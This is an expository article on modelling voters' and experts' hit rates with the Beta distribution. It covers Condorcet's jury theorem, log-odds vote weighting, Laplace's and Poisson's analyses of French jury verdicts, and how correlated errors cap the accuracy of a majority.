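# Beta-distributed expert reliability in the aggregation of votes and binary forecasts

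## Hit rates, majority votes and the Beta distribution

A jury voting on guilt and a hospital with three radiologists reading the same scan both have to combine several yes-or-no answers into one. Some people answer correctly more often than others. Since the eighteenth century, researchers have studied how to describe that variation and what to do about it, including in present-day work on crowdsourcing. They often describe it with the *Beta distribution*, a two-parameter family of probability distributions over the numbers between 0 and 1.

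The central quantity is a participant's *hit rate*, the probability p that the participant answers a binary question correctly. Other writers call it competence, accuracy or reliability. Someone who flips a coin has a hit rate of 1/2, so for many purposes the distance from 1/2 matters more than p itself. The *edge*, 2p − 1, measures that distance on a scale where a coin-flipper scores 0 and someone who is always right scores 1. Someone who is always wrong scores −1, and is as useful as someone who is always right to anyone who knows to reverse the answers.

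Hit rates require a correct answer that does not depend on the vote. There is clearly such an answer to whether a patient carries a virus. It is less clear that there is one to whether a candidate would make the best president. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), though, the problem in politics is often an ambiguous question rather than a missing fact, since "best" could mean best for the public good or best at satisfying the voters' preferences.

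### Condorcet's jury theorem

*Majority vote* counts every participant equally and takes the more popular answer. An odd number of voters rules out ties. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the first mathematical account of how well this rule does in 1785. His jury theorem rests on two assumptions:

1. Independence: whether one voter is right has no bearing on whether any other voter is right.
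2. Competence: all voters have the same hit rate, and it is above 1/2.

Given both, the probability that the majority is right rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches 1.

Take three voters with a hit rate of 0.6. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, where the 3 counts the ways to pick the one who errs. The majority is right in either event, so the group is right with probability 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648. For n voters the same count gives

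P(n, p) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, with i running from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i voters out of n. Five voters at 0.6 reach 68.3%, and 101 of them about 98%.

The limit of 1 comes from the law of large numbers. In a big enough group the share of correct votes settles near p, and if p is 0.6 that share is a majority. By the same reasoning, the probability of a correct majority falls toward 0 when the common hit rate is below 1/2. Three voters at 0.4 reach a correct majority only 35.2% of the time, and larger groups do worse. When p is just above 1/2, accuracy rises slowly with group size. *More, better or different?* (2024), a paper on the choice between enlarging a group and training its members, gives the slope of P(n, p) at p = 1/2 as roughly √(2n/π) for large n. A group of 101 voters at 0.51 is right with probability of about 0.5 + 0.01 × √(202/π)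 = 0.58, only 0.07 higher than a single voter.

Real groups seldom satisfy either assumption. A secret ballot stops voters from copying one another, but it doesn't remove the causes they have in common. Jurors who all heard the same convincing liar, for example, tend to err together. For that reason the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the claim that large groups are almost certain to be right as untenable. A jury whose members share one unknown hit rate is a simple model of such common causes.

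Unequal hit rates can also make a majority vote less accurate than its best voter. Suppose three independent voters have hit rates of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. The majority is right if the strong voter is right and at least one of the others agrees, which has probability 0.9 × (1 − 0.4²) = 0.756. It is also right if the strong voter is wrong and both of the others are right, which adds 0.1 × 0.6² = 0.036. The total is 0.792, below the strong voter's 0.9, even though each of the other two is better than a coin. The obvious remedy is to give the votes unequal weights.

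### The log-odds weight

In the economics paper *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), Nitzan and Paroush worked out how much weight each vote should get when the members of a group share a goal but differ in their ability to judge what serves it. One of their examples is a firm run by the heads of production, marketing and personnel.

Suppose the chair of a committee knows every member's hit rate, the members err independently, and yes and no are equally likely before anyone votes. Write A for the members who answer yes and B for those who answer no. If the truth is yes, everyone in A is right and everyone in B is wrong. By independence the probability of that pattern is the product of pᵢ over A times the product of (1 − pᵢ) over B. If the truth is no, the two groups swap roles, and the probability is the product of (1 − pᵢ) over A times the product of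 pᵢ over B. By Bayes' rule, the odds of yes after the vote equal the odds before it, which are 1 to 1, times the ratio of these two probabilities:

odds of yes = ∏ over A of pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ), divided by ∏ over B of pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ).

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums:

log-odds of yes = Σ over A of wᵢ − Σ over B of wᵢ, where wᵢ = log(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)).

A chair who always picks the likelier answer is right as often as the votes allow, and yes is the likelier answer exactly when this difference is positive. So each vote should count with its *log-odds weight* wᵢ, and the side with the larger total should win. If the chair had reason to favour yes before the vote, the logarithm of the prior odds of yes is added to the sum. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, note that machine-learning researchers know this rule as naive Bayes.

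In natural logarithms, a hit rate of 0.6 gives a weight of log 1.5 = 0.405 and a hit rate of 0.9 gives log 9 = 2.197. In the committee of three, the two weaker members' weights add up to only 0.811, so the strong member always decides the vote and the committee is right 90% of the time, compared with 79.2% under a simple majority. Six members at 0.6 would all have to agree to overrule one at 0.9, since 1.5⁵ = 7.6 is less than 9 and 1.5⁶ = 11.4 is more.

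A member with a hit rate of 1/2 gets weight log 1 = 0, so that member's vote has no effect. A member below 1/2 gets a negative weight, so the rule treats that person's yes as evidence for no. If everyone has the same hit rate above 1/2, the weights are equal and the rule reduces to majority vote. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) notes that each member's weight depends only on that member's hit rate, so a committee can gain or lose people without recalculating the other weights.

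Berend and Kontorovich define the committee potential Φ as the sum of (pᵢ − 1/2)wᵢ over the members, where pᵢ is a member's hit rate and wᵢ is the member's weight. They prove that the weighted vote is wrong with probability at most e^(−Φ/2), and that this probability is small only if Φ is large. A member with a hit rate of 0.9 adds 0.879 to Φ, more than twenty times the 0.041 added by a member at 0.6.

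All of this assumes that the hit rates are known, but a chair seldom knows them. A committee whose members have track records must estimate the hit rates from those records. Even without records, the chair may have a fair idea of how hit rates are distributed across the pool the members come from.

### The Beta distribution

A Beta distribution expresses such an idea with two positive numbers, α and β. Its density at the hit rate p is

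f(p) = p^(α−1) (1 − p)^(β−1) / B(α, β),

where B(α, β) is the constant that makes the total area under the curve equal 1. For whole-number parameters it is (α − 1)! (β − 1)! / (α + β − 1)!. The area between two hit rates is the share of the population whose hit rate falls between them. The mean and variance are

μ = α/(α + β) and σ² = αβ/((α + β)²(α + β + 1)) = μ(1 − μ)/(α + β + 1).

The ratio of α to β fixes the average hit rate, and their sum fixes how tightly individual hit rates cluster around that average. *The Beta-Binomial Bayesian Model*, a chapter of the textbook Bayes Rules!, illustrates the effect of the sum with Beta(5,5) and Beta(20,20), which both have a mean of 1/2 but have standard deviations of 0.151 and 0.078.

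| Distribution | Shape | Mean | Standard deviation | Share below 1/2 | Share above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1) | flat | 0.5 | 0.289 | 50% | 30% |
| Beta(6,4) | lopsided hill, peak at 0.625 | 0.6 | 0.148 | 25.4% | 27.0% |
| Beta(20,20) | narrow symmetrical hill | 0.5 | 0.078 | 50% | 0.4% |

Beta(1,1) makes every hit rate equally common, so people who are nearly always wrong are as numerous as people who are nearly always right. It does better as a statement of ignorance about one person than as a portrait of any real population. Beta(20,20) suits a group that knows next to nothing about the question: about 80% of its members have hit rates between 0.4 and 0.6. (An electorate of informed and uninformed voters needs a mixture of two curves.)

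Beta(6,4) could describe a pool of moderately good experts. Its density is 504 p⁵(1 − p)³, its mean is 6/10 = 0.6, and its variance is 0.6 × 0.4/11 = 0.0218, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.15. To find the share of these experts who are worse than a coin, one could integrate the density from 0 to 1/2, but there is a shortcut. Scatter nine points at random between 0 and 1. The position of the sixth smallest follows a Beta(6,4) distribution, and it lies below 1/2 exactly when at least six of the nine points do. That is the chance of six or more heads in nine tosses of a fair coin:

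(84 + 36 + 9 + 1)/2⁹ = 130/512 = 25.4%.

So the average expert in the pool is clearly better than a coin flip, but about one in four is worse. *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) proves that whenever α exceeds β, the share of experts with hit rates below 1/2 is smaller than the average error rate, β/(α + β), which is 40% for Beta(6,4).

### Pseudo-counts and updating

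The parameters also have a reading as *pseudo-counts*: α imagined past answers that were correct and β that were wrong. The reading earns its keep when real answers arrive. Suppose an expert from the pool has a track record of k correct answers on m questions whose answers the chair knows. For an expert with hit rate p, the probability of that record is proportional to pᵏ(1 − p)ᵐ⁻ᵏ. Bayes' rule multiplies this by the density of the pool, and the exponents add:

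p^(α+k−1) (1 − p)^(β+m−k−1).

This is again a Beta density, up to a constant. The chair's view of the expert moves from Beta(α, β) to Beta(α + k, β + m − k), adding the real answers to the imagined ones. Statisticians call a distribution that keeps its form in this way a *conjugate prior*.

Say an expert from the Beta(6,4) pool gets nine out of ten right. The new distribution is Beta(15,5), with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.094. The probability that this expert is really worse than a coin drops from 25.4% to 1.0%. The raw score was 0.9, and the estimate of 0.75 is well short of it. Hitchcock (2022), in lecture slides also titled *The Beta-Binomial Bayesian Model*, rewrites the updated mean in a form that explains the gap:

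(α + k)/(α + β + m) = [m/(α + β + m)] × (k/m) + [(α + β)/(α + β + m)] × μ.

The estimated hit rate is a weighted average of the expert's raw score and the pool's mean. With ten real answers and ten imagined ones, the two get equal weight, so a raw score of 0.9 and a pool mean of 0.6 give 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75. After a hundred real answers, the pool's mean would have a weight of only about 0.09.

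### Why the Beta, and how far to trust it

Theorists choose the Beta distribution mostly because it is convenient. Unlike a normal distribution, it keeps hit rates between 0 and 1. Its two parameters allow the average and the spread to vary separately, and updating it requires only addition. *Endogenous Epistemic Weighting under Heterogeneous Information* (2026) adopts it as a flexible benchmark, with α and β both above 1 so that the curve has a single peak between 0 and 1, and cites uses of it in the theory of group decisions going back to 1983.

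Using a Beta distribution for real hit rates needs evidence beyond its convenience, and mental testing provides some. In *True-Score Theory*, Lord (1964) modelled a test-taker's observed score as a binomial count around a fixed true score, the same set-up as an expert with a fixed hit rate answering m questions. He gave the true scores a Beta distribution, and the model fitted most of the score distributions he examined. But Lord used a four-parameter Beta, whose two extra parameters set the lowest and highest possible true score, so his result is weaker support for the two-parameter version, which runs from 0 to 1.

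The Beta distribution is most doubtful at its low end. Beta(6,4) puts a tenth of the population below 0.4, but workers who are reliably worse than chance seem to be rare among crowd workers, who label images or text online for small payments. *Truth Inference at Scale* (2019), a paper on combining their labels, observes this and attributes it largely to requesters screening them on past performance. One could cut the curve off at 1/2, but the same paper warns that this takes much more computation, and the mean of a truncated Beta has no formula as simple as α/(α + β).

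A crowd may also consist of two distinct groups. *Reliable Crowdsourcing for Multi-Class Labeling using Coding Theory* (2013) analyses a Beta crowd alongside a "spammer-hammer" crowd, in which some workers answer at random and the others are highly reliable. No single Beta density has peaks both at 1/2 and near 0.9.

Whether the misfit matters depends on the rule that combines the answers. For the crowdsourcing method in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (2011), the bound on the error rate depends on the distribution of hit rates only through q, the average squared edge, which for a Beta crowd is 1 − 4αβ/((α + β)(α + β + 1)). For Beta(6,4), q is 1 − 96/110 = 0.127, the same as for a crowd in which 12.7% of the workers are always right and the rest flip coins. The two crowds differ under majority vote, because the average hit rate is 0.6 in the first and 0.56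 in the second.

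## A jury whose members share one unknown hit rate

Condorcet's theorem takes the jurors' hit rate as given. No court knows that number, and it surely changes from trial to trial, since a case with three eyewitnesses is easier to judge than one that rests on a disputed signature. In 1816 Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how far to trust a verdict when the jurors share an unknown hit rate.

### Laplace's tribunal

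In *Sur l'application du calcul des probabilités à la philosophie naturelle* (1816), Laplace gave all the judges in a case one hit rate p, which can differ from case to case. If 501 of 1,001 judges vote one way and 500 the other, he argued, p can hardly be much above 1/2, because a higher value would make so close a vote improbable. A unanimous vote suggests strong proofs and a p near 1, unless a common prejudice has misled everyone. He assumed that, before the vote, p is equally likely to lie anywhere from 1/2 to 1. He ruled out lower values because he considered the decisions of such judges worth no more than a lottery. He also took guilt and innocence to be equally likely beforehand.

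Suppose a judges vote to convict and b to acquit. If the accused is guilty, that pattern of votes has probability pᵃ(1 − p)ᵇ. If the accused is innocent, it has probability (1 − p)ᵃpᵇ. Since p is unknown, each expression has to be averaged over the range from 1/2 to 1. Swapping p and 1 − p in the expression for innocence turns its average into that of pᵃ(1 − p)ᵇ over the range from 0 to 1/2. Guilt and innocence now have the same formula and differ only in the half of the interval they cover, so Bayes' rule gives

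P(conviction is wrong) = ∫ pᵃ(1 − p)ᵇ dp from 0 to 1/2, divided by the same integral from 0 to 1.

This ratio is the *regularized incomplete Beta function* at 1/2, written I½(a + 1, b + 1). It equals the share of a Beta(a + 1, b + 1) distribution that lies below 1/2. By the coin-tossing shortcut, it is also the chance of at least a + 1 heads in a + b + 1 tosses of a fair coin.

The French special tribunals of the time had eight judges and convicted on five votes. A 5–3 vote gives a Beta(6,4) posterior, and its mass below 1/2, the probability that the verdict is wrong, is 130/512 = 65/256, or 25.4%. A unanimous verdict by twelve jurors is wrong with probability 1/8192, the chance of thirteen heads in thirteen fair tosses. An 8–4 verdict is wrong with probability (715 + 286 + 78 + 13 + 1)/8192 = 1093/8192, or 13.3%. Laplace printed all three fractions and called 65/256 frightening, though he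 took some comfort in thinking that a judge who votes to acquit often means only that the evidence is insufficient.

Laplace also concluded that a verdict's reliability depends on more than its margin. A 4–2 verdict is wrong with probability 29/128 = 22.7%, and a 5–3 verdict, with the same margin of two, is less reliable. The English House of Lords convicted on a majority of twelve, however many peers voted. By Laplace's formula, a 112–100 verdict is wrong about one time in five, against one in 8,192 for a unanimous jury of twelve, although the margin is the same. He proposed setting the required majority so that the probability of error never exceeded 1/1024, the figure for nine unanimous jurors. A jury of twelve would then have to be unanimous, because an 11–1 verdict is wrong with probability 14/8192, about 1 in 585.

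### Poisson and the conviction statistics

In 1835 speakers in the French parliament cited Laplace's formula during a debate on the jury law. They argued that convictions by seven votes to five must include a great many mistakes, and the formula gives an error probability of 2380/8192, or 29%, for such convictions. Siméon-Denis Poisson, in *Recherches sur la probabilité des jugements, principalement en matière criminelle* (1835), thought the formula unsound. It contains only the two vote counts, so it gives the same answer whether the jurors are learned or ignorant. It assumes the accused has an even chance of guilt before the trial, although an arrest and an indictment have already established a presumption against him. Poisson also saw no reason to prefer a flat distribution for the hit rate between 1/2 and 1, since infinitely many other distributions also make jurors more likely to be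 right than wrong.

Poisson replaced Laplace's assumptions with two unknown constants and estimated both from court records. One is the probability p that a juror picked at random votes correctly. The other is the probability g that an accused person is guilty before the hearing begins. By "guilty" he meant that the proofs were strong enough to make a conviction necessary for public safety, which is also how Laplace had defined a just verdict. If the twelve jurors err independently, exactly i of them vote to convict with probability

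C(12, i) × [g pⁱ(1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ + (1 − g)(1 − p)ⁱ p¹²⁻ⁱ].

From 1825 to 1830, French juries convicted 61% of about 7,000 accused people a year, and convicted 7% of the accused by exactly seven votes to five. From these two rates, Poisson found that a juror votes correctly with probability p a little under 3/4 and that a proportion g = 0.64 of the accused were guilty. Rounding p to 3/4 reproduces both rates. A guilty person gets exactly seven votes to convict with probability 792 × 0.75⁷ × 0.25⁵ = 0.103, and an innocent one with probability 792 × 0.25⁷ × 0.75⁵ = 0.0115. The predicted share of the accused convicted by seven votes to five is 0.64 × 0.103 + 0.36 × 0.0115 = 0.070, and the predicted share convicted by seven or more votes is 0.64 × 0.946 + 0.36 × 0.014 = 0.61.

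With these values a 7–5 conviction is far less likely to be wrong than Laplace thought. The odds of guilt before the hearing are 0.64 to 0.36, or 16 to 9. Five of the seven votes to convict cancel against the five to acquit, and each of the remaining two multiplies the odds by 0.75/0.25 = 3. The final odds are 16 to 1, so the conviction is wrong with probability 1/17, the 0.06 that Poisson reported. With even odds before the hearing, the final odds would be 9 to 1 and the error 10%. Most of the drop from Laplace's 29% comes from fixing the hit rate at 3/4, and only a little from the prior probability of guilt.

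Court records can also provide evidence against Laplace's range. Let e be his error probability at a given split. If p is uniform between 1/2 and 1, a guilty person gets that many votes to convict with probability (2/13)(1 − e), and an innocent one with probability (2/13)e. Summing over seven to twelve votes gives conviction rates of 0.849 for the guilty and 0.074 for the innocent. These match the overall rate of 61% only if g, the proportion of the accused who are guilty, is about 0.69. The predicted share of the accused convicted by 7–5 votes is then (2/13) × (0.69 × 0.71 + 0.31 × 0.29) = 8.9%, well above the observed 7%.

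In 1831 France began to require eight votes for a conviction. Poisson, in *Note sur le calcul des probabilités* (1836), subtracted the 7% from the 61% and pointed out that the conviction rate had fallen to the predicted 54%. This confirms that juries went on voting as before, but it doesn't measure how often they were right, because the subtraction uses neither p nor g. In the same discussion, the geometer Louis Poinsot objected to likening witnesses and jurors to dice with some faces for truth and others for error, and called the exercise "a kind of aberration of the mind". Poisson answered that a critic should point to a mistake in the calculation or a conflict with observation.

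Jules Bienaymé, a statistician, did something close to that. Bienaymé, in *Probabilité des jugements et des témoignages* (1838), observed that a juror takes special care before writing the fatal yes and much less before writing no. The hit rate for guilty defendants should therefore differ from the hit rate for innocent ones. It should also vary with the kind of case, so that even much fuller court statistics would leave too many unknowns for the available equations. How much this matters becomes clear when the two hit rates are allowed to differ and the fit is repeated:

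| Hit rate, guilty accused | Hit rate, innocent accused | Guilty before trial | Convicted | Convicted 7–5 | 7–5 convictions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 64% | 61% | 7% | 5.9% |
| 0.745 | 0.85 | 65% | 61% | 7% | 0.3% |
| 0.775 | 0.65 | 60% | 61% | 7% | 34% |

In the last row, for example, the probability of exactly seven votes to convict is 0.0767 for the guilty and 792 × 0.35⁷ × 0.65⁵ = 0.0591 for the innocent. The share of all accused who are convicted 7–5 is then 0.6 × 0.0767 + 0.4 × 0.0591 = 0.0697. Wrongful convictions make up 0.4 × 0.0591 = 0.0236 of this, about a third. The same records are therefore consistent with either almost no mistakes or a great many. Poisson had noticed a starker ambiguity, since replacing p and g with 1 − p and 1 − g leaves every conviction rate unchanged. He chose the solution in which jurors are usually right and reserved the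 other for the tribunals of the Revolution.

Bienaymé also criticized Laplace for inferring a hit rate from one trial, which he compared to estimating the mix of white and black balls in a bag after drawing a single ball. The criticism is fair, because Laplace's result depends heavily on his starting assumption. But twelve votes on one case give some information about how hard the case was, an idea that two philosophers took up again in this century.

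### What the margin leaves out

If the hit rate p is known and the same for guilty and innocent defendants, only the margin of the vote matters. With even prior odds and a margin of d votes, the odds that the majority is right are (p/(1 − p))ᵈ to 1. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives an example in which fourteen advisers have a hit rate of 0.7. Their majority is right 93.8% of the time on average, but only 84.5% of the time when they split 8–6, since 1/(1 + (3/7)²) = 0.845. Under Laplace's flat range, an 8–6 majority is right 69.6% of the time, because such a close vote is a sign of a low hit rate.

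Romeijn and Atkinson (2009), in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, compare a jury of ten that votes 10–0 with a jury of a hundred that votes 56–44. At any fixed hit rate above 1/2, the larger jury is more trustworthy because its margin is twelve votes rather than ten. At 0.6, for instance, the odds that the majority is right are 1.5¹² = 130 to 1 for the larger jury and 1.5¹⁰ = 58 to 1 for the smaller. Romeijn and Atkinson find this suspect. Allowing two standard deviations either way, a 10–0 vote is unsurprising only if the hit rate is at least 0.786, and a 56–44 vote only if it is at most 0.606, so no single hit rate makes both results unsurprising.

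Their remedy is to treat the hit rate as unknown and let the vote inform it. They give the jurors one hit rate for a true hypothesis and another for a false one, each uniform between 1/2 and 1. Only one of the two applies in any case, because the accused is either guilty or not, so both fit on a single scale from 0 to 1. The error probability is then I½(a + 1, b + 1), which is Laplace's formula. Letting the two hit rates differ, as Bienaymé wanted, therefore leaves the formula unchanged as long as both have the same uniform distribution. The formula changes only if jurors are known to judge guilty defendants better than innocent ones, or the reverse.

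The unanimous jury of ten is now right with probability 1 − 1/2¹¹ = 0.9995, and the divided jury of 100 with probability 0.884. Romeijn and Atkinson prove that if the margin stays fixed as the jury grows, the chance of error approaches 1/2. If the margin grows faster than the square root of the jury's size, the chance of error approaches 0.

They concede that ten people in one room may be unanimous because of groupthink, and suggest allowing for this by starting from a distribution that peaks at 1/2. Replacing the flat distribution on their single scale with Beta(5,5) raises the error for the 10–0 vote to I½(15, 5) = 1.0%, about twenty times the earlier figure. The error for the 56–44 vote rises only from 11.6% to about 12.5%. The small jury is still more likely to be right, but its near-certainty came largely from the flat starting distribution.

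### One draw per question, one draw per person

So far, the whole jury has shared one hit rate, which varies from case to case (*one draw per question*). Alternatively, each juror could have a separate hit rate from the same distribution (*one draw per person*). Oscar Sheynin, the translator of Poisson's *Researches into the Probabilities of Judgements in Criminal and Civil Cases* (1837), remarks that Poisson never mentioned dependence between jurors' decisions, which Antoine Augustin Cournot tried to study soon afterwards. Of the two models, only one draw per question makes the jurors' decisions dependent.

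If each juror in the 5–3 vote instead draws a separate hit rate from Laplace's range, a juror about whom nothing else is known votes correctly with probability 3/4, the average of that range. Learning how one juror voted on a case with a known answer would not change this probability for the others. The probability of the vote pattern therefore depends on the distribution's average but not its spread. It is (3/4)⁵(1/4)³ given guilt and (1/4)⁵(3/4)³ given innocence. The ratio is 3² = 9, so the verdict is wrong with probability 1/10, compared with 65/256 when the jurors share one hit rate.

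| Vote | Wrong if the jury shares one draw | Wrong if each juror has a separate draw |
|---|---|---|
| 4–2 | 22.7% | 10% |
| 5–3 | 25.4% | 10% |
| 7–5 | 29.1% | 10% |
| 8–4 | 13.3% | 1.2% |
| 12–0 | 1 in 8,192 | 1 in 531,442 |
| 112–100 | about 20% | 1 in 531,442 |

Treating a 112–100 vote like a 12–0 vote, which Laplace called a great error, is exactly right if each juror's hit rate is drawn separately. The table also shows that he and Poisson disagreed about whether the twelve jurors on a case share one hit rate. They nearly agreed about the average juror, since Laplace's range has a mean of 3/4, almost the figure that Poisson estimated from the court records.

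The spread of votes over many trials can settle that disagreement, though a single verdict cannot. If the twelve jurors' hit rates are drawn separately with an average of 3/4, all twelve agree on the first ballot in 0.75¹² + 0.25¹² = 3.2% of cases. If they share one hit rate drawn from Laplace's range, they agree in 2/13 = 15.4%. The French records could not show the difference, because juries had to declare the vote count only when it was 7–5.

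In practice, a hit rate depends on both the person and the question. A separate draw for each juror is more realistic when jurors differ mainly in skill and each sees different evidence, while one shared draw is more realistic when they all hear the same evidence.

### The accuracy ceiling

For large groups the distinction matters even more. Suppose the shared hit rate of a jury follows a Beta(α, β) distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Two jurors are both right with probability equal to the average of p², which is μ² + σ². If they were independent it would be μ². The excess σ² is the covariance of their votes, and dividing it by the variance of a single vote, μ(1 − μ), gives their correlation:

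ρ = σ²/(μ(1 − μ)) = 1/(α + β + 1).

For Beta(6,4) the correlation is 1/11 ≈ 0.09. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a paper on trading signals produced by language models, inverts the formula to get the distribution from a measured mean and correlation: α = μ(1 − ρ)/ρ and β = (1 − μ)(1 − ρ)/ρ. It proves that for any fixed mean between 1/2 and 1, the accuracy of a three-person majority falls as the correlation rises.

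If jurors share one hit rate p, drawn from Beta(6,4), and vote independently given p, the number of correct votes follows a Beta-binomial distribution. A majority of three jurors is correct with probability 3p² − 2p³. The average of p² is (6 × 7)/(10 × 11) = 0.3818 and the average of p³ is (6 × 7 × 8)/(10 × 11 × 12) = 0.2545, so the average accuracy is 1.1455 − 0.5091 = 0.636. Three independent voters with a fixed hit rate of 0.6, the mean of Beta(6,4), reach 0.648.

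The gap widens as the group grows. By Condorcet's theorem, a very large group is almost always right on questions where p is above 1/2 and almost always wrong where p is below 1/2. Its accuracy therefore tends to the probability that p exceeds 1/2, which for Beta(6,4) is 1 − 130/512 = 0.746.

| Voters | One draw per question | One draw per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.636 | 0.648 |
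| 11 | 0.689 | 0.753 |
| 101 | 0.737 | 0.98 |
| no limit | 0.746 | 1 |

A majority vote among eleven independent voters, each with a hit rate of 0.6, is right more often than a majority vote among any number of voters who share one hit rate drawn from Beta(6,4). A standard formula from survey statistics also gives a number near eleven. It treats n answers with pairwise correlation ρ as equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, which approaches 1/ρ as n grows, and 1/ρ is 11 for Beta(6,4).

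The conversion is only a rule of thumb, because the correlation does not determine the ceiling. Beta(6,4) has mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.148. A hit rate of 0.748 on half the questions and 0.452 on the other half has the same mean and the same correlation between votes, but its ceiling is 0.5. A hit rate of 0.51 on 73% of questions and 0.842 on the rest also has the same mean and correlation, but its ceiling is 1. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) similarly reports, from the theory of correlated voting, that the same set of pairwise correlations can occur with very different majority accuracies. A large crowd's accuracy depends on how often the hit rate falls below 1/2. In Laplace's range it never does, so his tribunals would become infallible as they grew, though more slowly than Condorcet's.

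Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) give reasons to expect hit rates below 1/2. In their example, a government asks its economic advisers in late 2007 whether a recession is coming, and keeps them from talking to each other. The advisers still read the same data and trust the same theories, and may even have headaches from the same weather. If the published balance sheets make the banks look healthier than they are, most reasonable economists will be wrong. The advisers' votes are independent only given everything that influences more than one of them. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore define the hit rate relative to the problem, which includes the evidence and circumstances as well as the true answer.

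A decent average hit rate then doesn't prevent a panel from becoming less accurate as it grows. In their illustration, half of all problems are easy, with a hit rate of 0.99, and half are difficult, with a hit rate of 0.49, so each adviser is right 74% of the time. A very large panel gets every easy problem right and almost every difficult one wrong, so its accuracy approaches 50%. With 101 advisers, the majority is right on about 42% of difficult problems and 71% of all problems. The decline is slow, and it takes about 10,000 advisers to bring the overall figure down to 51%.

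To guarantee that larger groups do better, Dietrich and Spiekermann require that a hit rate of 1/2 + x be at least as common as one of 1/2 − x, for every x. Two voters who join an odd-sized group can change the outcome only if the group is split by a single vote and both side with the minority. Their net effect on accuracy is C(n, m) × (2p − 1) × (p(1 − p))ᵐ, where p is the hit rate, n is the old size and m = (n + 1)/2. The group therefore gains as much at 1/2 + x as it loses at 1/2 − x, and it improves on balance if the better hit rates are more common. In the illustration with easy and difficult problems, there are no problems at 0.51 to offset the difficult ones at 0.49.

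A Beta distribution with α above β always passes this test, because its density at 1/2 + x exceeds its density at 1/2 − x by a factor of ((1/2 + x)/(1/2 − x))^(α − β). This is why the shared-draw column for Beta(6,4) rises at every step. The limit in their theorem is the probability that p exceeds 1/2, plus half the probability that p equals 1/2. In their summary, large crowds are fallible but better than small groups.

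The economist Krishna Ladha had reached a related result by another route in 1993. He assumed only that voters are interchangeable, meaning that any set of them is as likely to be right as any other set of the same size. A theorem of the mathematician Bruno de Finetti shows that an unlimited supply of interchangeable voters always behaves as if one hit rate were drawn for the question and everyone then voted independently at that rate. Anyone who cannot tell the voters apart is therefore committed to the one-draw-per-question model, but need not believe that a draw literally happens or that the hit rate follows a Beta distribution.

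Ladha proved that a majority is more accurate than a single voter if the distribution of the hit rate has a single symmetrical peak and a mean above 1/2, is confined to values above 1/2, or is a Beta distribution with a mean above 1/2. Dietrich and Spiekermann show that all three cases satisfy the condition of their own theorem, which adds that accuracy rises with the size of the jury. They also correct a small error in Ladha's result, which overlooked that a majority cannot beat a single voter who is always right. Because the voters share one draw of the hit rate, the model allows only correlations of zero or more between their votes. It therefore excludes a committee chosen for its opposing biases, whose errors may be negatively correlated and which may do better than independent voters would.

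Because of the ceiling, improving voters' hit rates can raise accuracy more than adding voters. Under Beta(6,4), going from 101 voters to a million raises the majority's accuracy by less than one percentage point. Raising the average hit rate from 0.6 to 0.7, by moving to Beta(7,3), lifts the ceiling from 74.6% to 1 − 46/512 = 91.0%. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that education matters in a way that Condorcet's theorem hides, since in Condorcet's model a large enough electorate makes up for almost any lack of knowledge. They also defend discussion before a vote, because it may turn difficult problems into easy ones. Discussion adds a common influence, but this is harmless in their model because the problem already includes common influences.

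### Imitation as a source of the Beta distribution

So far the Beta distribution of the shared hit rate has been an assumption. In *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks*, Braha and de Aguiar derive it from a simple model of social influence. A population contains n free voters and two groups of zealots, who never change their minds: α who always support the correct answer and β who always support the wrong one. At each step, a randomly chosen free voter either keeps their opinion or copies someone chosen at random from everybody else, zealots included. After a long time, the free voters take a majority vote.

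Let k be the number of free voters who currently hold the correct opinion. It rises by one when the chosen voter is wrong and copies someone who is right, which has probability proportional to (n − k)(k + α). It falls from k + 1 back to k with probability proportional to (k + 1)(n − k − 1 + β). In the long run, moves up from k must be as frequent as moves down from k + 1, so the long-run probabilities of the two counts satisfy

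P(k + 1)/P(k) = (n − k)(k + α) / ((k + 1)(n − k − 1 + β)).

This is exactly the ratio between neighbouring terms of the Beta-binomial distribution with parameters α and β. The free voters' initial opinions and stubbornness do not affect it, provided that they sometimes copy. As n grows, the distribution of the share of free voters who are right approaches Beta(α, β), and the accuracy of the majority tends to 1 − I½(α, β).

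Here the pseudo-counts α and β are the numbers of zealots for and against the truth. With six zealots for the truth and four against, a free voter who consulted only zealots would be right 60% of the time. A huge crowd of free voters who also copy one another is right 74.6% of the time. The inequality for the share of hit rates below 1/2 implies that such a crowd beats a single voter whenever α exceeds β, which Braha and de Aguiar present as social interaction amplifying weak signals. However, the same crowd would do better still if each member consulted only the zealots and ignored the other free voters, since its probability of being right would then approach 1.

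Both the number of zealots and their ratio matter. With sixty for the truth and forty against, a single voter's accuracy is still 60%, but the correlation between votes drops to 1/101 and the ceiling rises to about 98%. As both numbers grow in proportion, the free voters' influence on one another becomes negligible and Condorcet's result holds again.

The proof assumes that everyone is equally likely to copy everyone else. Braha and de Aguiar leave sparse and clustered networks to later work, along with voters who differ in the quality of their information. Low hit rates also mean something different here than they do for the economic advisers. The crowd is wrong because opinion has drifted, not because the question is harder, and a later vote on the same question might go the other way.

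## An electorate of informed and uninformed voters

In a large electorate, some people follow the issue at stake and many do not. Suppose that each voter's hit rate is drawn separately and that voters err independently. Then the accuracy ceiling on a jury with one shared hit rate does not apply, though any common influence on the voters would partly restore it.

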